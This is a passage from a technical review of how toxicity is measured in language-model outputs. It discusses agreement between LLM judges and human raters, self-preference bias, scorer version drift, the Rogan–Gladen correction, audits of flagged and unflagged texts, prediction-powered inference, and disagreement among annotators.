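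*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found a similar gap between criteria when three LLM judges graded replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The majority verdict had a kappa of 0.97 with the human consensus on whether a reply failed to refer the user for help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's beliefs. Overall, the majority verdict's kappa was 0.74, no better than the 0.75 of the best single judge, Gemini.

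By this reasoning, judges should agree well on slurs and direct insults but less well on insinuation or sarcasm. If a suppression method removes the obvious cases first, the remaining cases will be the ones judges disagree on most. The choice of judge would then matter more after suppression than before, though none of these studies tested this directly.

Different judges can still agree very closely on how much a method reduces a trait. *PERSONA* (2026) used vectors to strengthen and weaken personality traits in a language model, then had judge models from three companies score the same responses from 0 to 100. The figures below show the average score before and after steering against the trait.

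| Trait | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45.4 → 23.2 | 44.9 → 24.0 | 46.1 → 22.8 |
| Inventive | 63.3 → 42.3 | 65.0 → 40.1 | 62.9 → 43.5 |
| Nervous | 13.0 → 6.6 | 12.8 → 7.0 | 13.5 → 6.2 |

The scores from all three judges would support the conclusion that steering roughly halved the outgoing and nervous traits. The judges shared one rubric, and averaging over many responses cancels some of the disagreement about individual texts. On a separate set of 200 responses, GPT-4.1-mini's and Claude's scores each had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts. Traits in that set ranged from strongly suppressed to strongly amplified, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than it would be among responses with similar scores.

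Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared LLM and expert judgments of replies to hate speech. When OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B judged which replies were more coherent, their kappa with each other was 0.76, but OLMo's kappa with the experts was only 0.21. The gap was larger for suitability, where OLMo's agreement with another model reached 0.75 but its agreement with the experts never exceeded 0.04. Models trained on similar text can misjudge the trait in the same way, and adding more of them to a panel would then make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

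### Judges of toxicity itself

Vaugrante and Hagendorff provide the most direct evidence on toxicity. They tested ten judge models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, which gave 120 configurations. Each configuration rated 521 sentences that Grok 4.1 had written at varying levels of toxicity. Fifteen people also rated each sentence from 1 to 7.

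On average, a configuration's mean toxicity rating differed from the human mean by 0.16 points on the seven-point scale. Errors on individual sentences were larger, averaging more than half a point in 83% of the configurations, but overratings and underratings offset each other in the mean. Some of this error may reflect uncertainty in the human ratings, since people disagreed more about toxicity than about whether a sentence was positive or negative.

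The choice of scale had the largest effect, shifting the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of that shift came from a scale of −3 to 3. Without it, changing the scale moved the average by only 0.07 points. On the −3 to 3 scale, −3 means no toxicity, but a judge may well use the midpoint, 0, to mean neutral. If it gives a harmless sentence a 0, converting the score to the 1–7 scale turns it into a 4. This mistake could distort a suppression study much more, because nearly all the texts are harmless and each one could receive a middling score.

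More detailed prompts improved agreement with people, raising alpha from 0.91 for the shortest prompts to 0.94 for the longest. No model was consistently the best judge of toxicity: six models came first in at least one of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, and GLM-5.3 came first in four combinations and ninth in two. Researchers who validate each judge with only one prompt may therefore choose a judge that would have done badly with another prompt. Averaging the scores of three different models reduced the deviation from the human ratings by 35%.

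These results look much more favourable than Zhang's, partly because the studies measured different things. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged graded scores over sentences that covered most of the toxicity range, while Zhang counted yes-or-no verdicts. A small change in strictness barely moves an average score, but it can reverse the verdict on every text near the threshold. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also varied the amount of detail in the prompt, whereas Zhang varied its wording.

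Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that Perspective underrated toxicity by 0.82 points and Detoxify by 1.03, and they conclude that LLM judges are largely preferable to these older classifiers. This comparison needs caution because they converted Perspective's score, which expresses confidence, not severity, directly into a rating from 1 to 7 and compared it with human ratings of severity. A mildly rude sentence that everyone considers rude could properly get a high score from Perspective and a low rating from people. The result is good evidence against using Perspective to measure severity, but weaker evidence that it is worse at separating toxic from harmless text.

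In a separate task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same ten models mark answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. On questions where nearly all configurations agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. More detailed prompts generally made judges stricter. Reducing a model's reasoning effort had no clear effect on accuracy or strictness.

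When a trait is rare, its measured rate depends heavily on whether the judge's errors are misses or false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a model's 10,000 texts are toxic and that two judges each misclassify 50 texts, so both are 99.5% accurate. If the first judge's errors are all misses, the measured rate is 0.5%. If the second judge's errors are all false alarms, the measured rate is 1.5%, three times as high.

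Results are weaker on real messages than on generated sentences. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three game researchers labelled 100 live-stream chat messages, half of them toxic. Their average kappa was 0.53 with the model and 0.55 with each other. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but many messages were still disputed. With this much disagreement, a different group of annotators could make the same judge look better or worse.

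The persona in the prompt can also affect verdicts on hateful language. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) had four language models label hate speech while playing 16 personality types. The labels changed with both the model and the personality. Researchers rarely assign a toxicity judge a personality type, but many tell it to be an expert moderator, and Zhang's results suggest that even this kind of instruction needs testing.

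### Judges that grade their own model's text

A judge may favour text written by itself or a related model, which researchers call self-preference. This could make one company's model look less toxic than another's, and could also distort a comparison of the same model before and after suppression. For example, a researcher might fine-tune a model on polite answers written by GPT-5.5 and then use GPT-5.5 as the judge. The training would make the model's output more like the judge's own, so any self-preference would lower the toxicity score after suppression but not before.

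In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam task, Gemini 3.7 Flash was unusually willing to accept wrong answers, and all the answers it judged had been written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every group of questions and every configuration, at least 96.6% of the judge's errors favoured the answer. They suggest that this may reflect something close to self-preference. Gemini 3.7 Flash may equally be lenient towards any model's answers, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because it included no answers from other companies' models.

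The safety evaluation by Vishnubhotla and colleagues has the same problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses and was also one of the six judges. It gave every piece of regulated advice the same verdict in all six languages, presumably "safe". Gemma and Command-A, which had written none of the advice, also gave almost uniform verdicts, so GPT-4o-mini may not have been favoring its own work.

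Zhang's data show no obvious favouritism by the judge towards its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its own answers along with those of five other models, and under 11 of the 12 prompts it gave itself the second- or third-highest harmful rate. It might still have been too lenient with itself, but this can't be checked without human labels to show what its rate should have been.

Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing a judge from a company whose models they aren't testing. Zhou and colleagues chose Claude because their five models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Another option is to repeat the grading. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, rescored every model's responses with judges from two other companies.

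Validating a judge model only on text from other models can't show whether it scores its own text differently. Zeng and colleagues used the open model gpt-oss-20b to score 53 traits in two models, one of which was gpt-oss-20b itself. To validate the judge, they compared its scores for three traits with those of GPT-4.1-mini on text from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B. The two judges showed similar trends, but the comparison included no text written by gpt-oss-20b.

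Measuring self-preference requires at least two judges and text from both of their models. Suppose judge A flags 6% of its own model's texts and 10% of judge B's, while judge B flags 9% of A's texts and 10% of its own. Both judges flag the same share of B's texts, but A flags three percentage points fewer of A's texts than B does. That gap could be self-preference by A, or B could be flagging A's texts too often because of their style. Human labels for the texts on which the judges disagree would show which judge was wrong.

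## Correcting and reporting a suppression result

No single method fixes every scorer error. Freezing the scorer prevents version drift but does not correct its mistakes. Statistical methods can correct for those mistakes, but they need human labels, and human labelers also make mistakes and disagree.

### Keeping the scorer fixed

Researchers can keep a scorer from changing unnoticed by downloading its weights and recording the exact version. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models for new projects, and ask researchers to disclose the system prompt and parameters of any LLM that judges toxicity. Since rewording a judge's prompt can more than double a measured rate, Zhang suggests also reporting the range of benchmark results across several wordings.

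To compare a new method with older ones, researchers should score all the outputs with the same version of the classifier, ideally on the same date. This is possible only if earlier teams published their outputs. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore ask authors to release their models' texts with the scores, the code and the date of scoring. They advise treating an old result's scores as outdated if the texts behind it are unavailable.

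One proposal for benchmarks that keep adding models is a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the maintainers rescore with every addition. If the scorer flagged 100 of 1,000 control texts in January and flags 80 in June, the scorer has changed. The maintainers then rescore every earlier model, and mark or remove the results of any model they can't rescore. With an LLM judge, they should also score the control set twice on the same day to see how much the verdicts vary by chance. The set needs texts close to the threshold and texts in several dialects, because an update may affect only some kinds of text.

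These steps make results comparable, but the results can still be wrong. A frozen scorer applies the same doubtful definition and produces the same false positives every time, and it is never updated to recognize new slurs.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If researchers know a scorer's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the observed rate to the true rate. As shown earlier,

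observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate.

Subtracting the false-alarm floor from both sides and dividing by the factor in front of the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The scorer in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, so the denominator is 0.77. Before suppression, the observed rate of 18.4% gives (0.184 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 20%. After suppression, the observed rate of 3.77% gives (0.0377 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 1%. The corrected rates match the true rates and give the real reduction of 95%, whereas the observed rates give 80%.

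Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers for six models. The researchers used a tenth of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to check the corrected results, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the human result at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

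### Why each model and dialect needs its own error rates

Suppression often changes a scorer's error rates, so rates measured on the original model's output may not apply to the suppressed model's. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the true rate changes, as long as the scorer's error rates stay the same. Measuring those error rates after suppression is harder because the suppressed model produces few toxic texts.

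In the earlier example of a method that only makes insults politer, the observed rate falls from 18.4% to 12.4% although the true rate stays at 20%. Correcting the 12.4% with the scorer's old sensitivity gives 12.2%. This makes the error worse, because the apparent reduction grows from 33% to 39%.

The same can happen with dialects. In the earlier example, two dialects each had a true rate of 1%, but the observed rates were 3.8% and 6.7%. Correcting both with the first dialect's specificity gives 1.0% and 4.9%. This makes the second dialect look almost five times as toxic as the first, up from nearly twice before the correction.

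Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which correcting with shared error rates ranked two models in the wrong order. Language models judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered exam questions correctly. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, was poor at recognising Gemma's wrong answers, so its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

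Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but gave a wide interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, along with the difference between the models and its confidence interval. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but failing to find one doesn't prove that sharing them is safe. In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind.

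### Instability near the floor

When the observed rate is close to the false-alarm floor, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. If researchers estimate the specificity as 0.965 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate in the running example drops from 1% to 0.35%. With an estimate of 0.96, it becomes −0.3%, which is impossible.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. Let o be the observed rate among n scored texts and π the corrected rate. Let s₀ be the specificity, estimated from m₀ harmless texts, and s₁ the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ toxic texts. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

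[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − π)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + π² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)².

With 10,000 scored outputs, 500 labelled harmless texts and 100 labelled toxic ones, the estimated rate after suppression has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, which is as large as the estimate itself. About 94% of the variance comes from estimating the scorer's specificity on the harmless texts. Labelling 500 random outputs of the suppressed model by hand, without the scorer, would give a standard error of only 0.4 points, so the correction is less precise here than using no scorer.

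Lee and colleagues made the same comparison on Chatbot Arena for seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6. None gave a more precise result than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

Published uses of the correction have produced estimates below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to check whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the paper estimated specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a model to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero. The model's estimated specificity of 0.968 comes from 94 labelled pairs with three false alarms, so the real false-alarm rate could be from under 1% to about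 9%. An estimate of zero therefore means only that the rate was too low to measure.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged texts

Researchers can avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity by having people check a random sample of the flagged outputs and another of the unflagged ones. Suppose the scorer flags 377 of a suppressed model's 10,000 outputs, and people check 700 outputs across the two samples.

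| | Outputs | Audited | Toxic in audit | Estimated toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 377 | 200 | 42 (21%) | 79 |
| Not flagged | 9,623 | 500 | 1 (0.2%) | 19 |
| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 43 | 98 |

The estimated true rate is 98 in 10,000, or about 1%. Dividing the 43 toxic texts by the 700 audited ones would give 6%, which is far too high because the audit included more than half of the flagged texts but only a twentieth of the others.

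Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged texts. One toxic text in 500 is compatible with a rate from almost zero to about 1.1%, so the unflagged outputs could contain between one and 107 toxic texts. The flagged group probably contains between 65 and 94. Together, these limits put the true rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.9%. The scorer's sensitivity is even less certain, since it could have caught nearly all the toxic texts or fewer than half. Even if none of the 500 had been toxic, the unflagged outputs could still contain about 70 toxic texts.

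If the original model's true rate was 20%, the audit shows that the method removed at least 90% of the toxic text. To tell whether the method is better than another with a true rate of 1.5%, researchers would have to label many more unflagged texts. If the scorer returns a number instead of a yes-or-no label, they can sample more heavily just below the threshold, where missed toxicity is more likely, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

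The audit doesn't rely on assumptions about the scorer's errors, so it works even if the suppression method changed those errors or used the same scorer as a filter. But it gives only an average over all outputs, so researchers who want to compare dialects need a separate audit for each. They should also hide the scorer's verdict from the annotators, because seeing it draws them towards agreeing with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

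### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small random sample of human labels with a scorer's labels on a much larger set. Suppose people label 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs and find 12 toxic, while the scorer flags 40 of the same 1,000. The scorer's rate in this sample is 2.8 percentage points too high. Subtracting 2.8 points from the scorer's rate of 3.77% on all 10,000 outputs gives an estimate of 0.97%.

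When toxicity is rare, the scorer's false alarms make this simple version less precise than the human labels alone. Its standard error in the example is about 0.6 points, compared with 0.3 for the labels. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the scorer a weight λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (observed rate in all outputs − observed rate in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the scorer. PPI++ uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. Here that λ is about 0.21, which gives an estimate of 1.15%.

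How much the scorer helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth. If people label n of N outputs, the effective number of labels is

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

In the running example, ρ² falls from 0.63 before suppression to 0.16 afterwards, even though the scorer's error rates stay the same. The scorer makes 500 human labels as informative as about 1,250 before suppression, but only about 590 after it. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using, so this scorer would meet the recommendation on the original model and fall below the 0.2 cutoff on the suppressed one. When a trait is rare, an audit that samples flagged texts more heavily gets more information from the same number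 of human labels. The 700 labels in the audit above are as informative as about 2,000 random ones, whereas PPI++ would make 700 random labels as informative as about 820.

PPI needs human labels for outputs of the model under test. In the running example, the scorer undercounts the original model's toxicity by 1.6 points. Adding that to the suppressed model's observed rate would give 5.4% instead of the correct 1%. The labelled texts should also be a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of PPI for evaluating AI assume that earlier results didn't influence which items people label, and develops a version for cases where they did.

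Arawjo tested corrected versions of nine common significance tests in simulations with many kinds of judge bias. When two conditions were really the same, the corrected tests found a difference about 5% of the time, as intended, while tests on raw judge scores did so much more often. In one simulation with yes-or-no verdicts, the raw test gave a false positive about 37% of the time even though the judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81, so high agreement does not justify skipping the correction.

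Arawjo advises labelling at least 30 items per condition, using the same items in every condition if the comparison is paired, and adjusting the judge's prompt only on separate data. A minimum of 30 is much too low for a well-suppressed trait, because if 1% of outputs are toxic, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing no toxic text.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on Jigsaw's toxic comments, a hate-speech collection and a language model's answers to safety prompts. The method uses a small set of human labels and a much larger set of LLM verdicts to decide whether to certify that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. It estimates the LLM judge's error rates and makes the test stricter when those estimates are uncertain. It kept wrongful certifications to about 5%, but the judge had to be good enough for the method to be better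 than human labels alone at recognising models that deserved certification.

PPI usually did better than Feng and colleagues' method, and neither matched an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates. On the toxicity and hate-speech data, the models being certified were classifiers, so the failure rate measured how often they misclassified a comment, not how often a model wrote something toxic. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare, as they usually are after suppression.

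PPI++ can't correct for a very poor judge either. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the 95% interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true value. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tries to exclude the worst verdicts from the calculation by using a classifier to pick out the comparisons on which the judge probably agrees with people. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human preferences in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots.

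### Panels of judges

A panel of judges reduces errors that its members make independently. Suppose three judges each have the sensitivity and specificity of the running example, and a text counts as toxic if at least two flag it. If their errors are independent, the panel's sensitivity is about 0.90 and its false-alarm rate drops from 3% to 0.26%. At a true rate of 1%, the measured rate would be 1.2%, instead of 3.8% with a single judge.

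The benefit mostly disappears if the judges make errors on the same texts. Suppose all three wrongly flag the same 2% of harmless texts, perhaps because those texts mention gay people, and each judge also wrongly flags another 1% at random. Each judge still has a false-alarm rate of 3%, but the panel's rate is 2%. Adding more judges with the same bias would not lower the panel's rate further.

In practice, panels of judges vary in how much they help. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, averaging three judges brought toxicity ratings closer to human ones, but apologies still biased the panel that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose. Combining different prompts for one judge can also help. Feng and colleagues found that on Jigsaw's comments, this gave higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms than either of two single prompts. Arawjo describes a scenario in which a panel of judges leads to a highly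 significant but false finding, even though the panel had shown "substantial agreement" with people when validated on separate data.

Researchers should treat the combined verdict of a panel of judges as a single scorer and audit it like any other. The audit can also show how often all the judges make the same mistake, which their agreement alone can't reveal.

### When people disagree

All these corrections treat human judgement as the truth, but people disagree about toxicity. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or that researchers have a rule for settling disputes, and Feng and colleagues leave disagreement to future work. A correction can only bring the scorer's result closer to what the chosen annotators would have said. If those annotators misread African American English as abusive, the corrected rate will include their mistake.

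Annotator errors also put a floor under the measured toxicity rate. If an annotator wrongly marks one in 200 harmless texts as toxic, an audit of a harmless model would estimate its toxicity rate at about 0.5%. Taking the majority verdict of three annotators would remove most of this error if their mistakes were independent, but not if all three were unfamiliar with the same dialect.

Researchers therefore need to say who the annotators were, what they knew about the speaker and the context, and how their votes were combined. The rule for combining votes can change the result considerably. Suppose five people read each of the 200 flagged texts in the audit. All five call 20 texts toxic, at least three call 42 toxic, and at least one calls 80 toxic. Scaled up to all 377 flagged texts, these counts give about 38, 79 or 151 toxic texts. If a suppression method reduces the rate by a similar proportion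 under all three rules, its success doesn't depend on how the researchers settled disagreements. If it reduces only the number of texts that all five call toxic, it has removed the obvious insults and left the disputed ones.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that affected communities should help define toxicity, and that researchers should report systematic disagreement between groups of annotators instead of averaging it away. An overall rate could hide that a method works well by most annotators' standards but not by those of the people a text is about. Researchers can also compare an LLM judge with the full spread of human ratings, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) measures how far the distribution of a judge's ratings is from that of human ratings.

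Disagreement between annotators also limits how much hand labelling a judge can replace. Arawjo advises combining judges with human labels only if people would reach "substantial agreement", which usually means a kappa above 0.6, and otherwise labelling everything by hand. The annotators in the study by Welbl and colleagues reached 0.49 on a similar measure. Labelling more by hand would estimate the division of opinion more precisely, but researchers would still have to decide whose opinion should count.

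### What a successor to Perspective would need

Hartmann and colleagues set five technical requirements for a tool to replace Perspective:

- **Reproducibility:** every result identifies the model, dataset and metric behind it, with a fixed version that others can cite and run again.
- **Validity:** the developers state which construct the tool measures, under what conditions, and where it stops applying.
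- **Contextuality:** the tool accepts information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and reports when this information is missing.
- **Uncertainty:** the score reflects how far people agree about a text, not how confident the model is.
- **Multilinguality:** the developers test every supported language separately and publish each result.

They conclude that no available classifier is both reproducible and valid. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation service can change while keeping the same name. Researchers who use guard models seldom carefully track the versions of their policy prompts.

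This conclusion comes from a position paper that compares the tools' documented features with the requirements. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test how accurately the tools classify text. The weakness they identify in guard models also comes partly from how researchers use them. A team can save a guard model's weights, publish the exact policy prompt, and audit the guard's verdicts on its own models' outputs. These steps would make the result reproducible and provide evidence of validity for that study. They wouldn't make the guard model a general replacement for Perspective, because a team with a different model, language or definition of toxicity would need new human labels.

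Some of the requirements also conflict with privacy, because a tool that considers the speaker, the target and the conversation has to process more personal data, often about people who are already frequent targets of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for testing language models, as a working example of versioning. Its contributors give each test a version number and raise it whenever a change would make new results incomparable with old ones.
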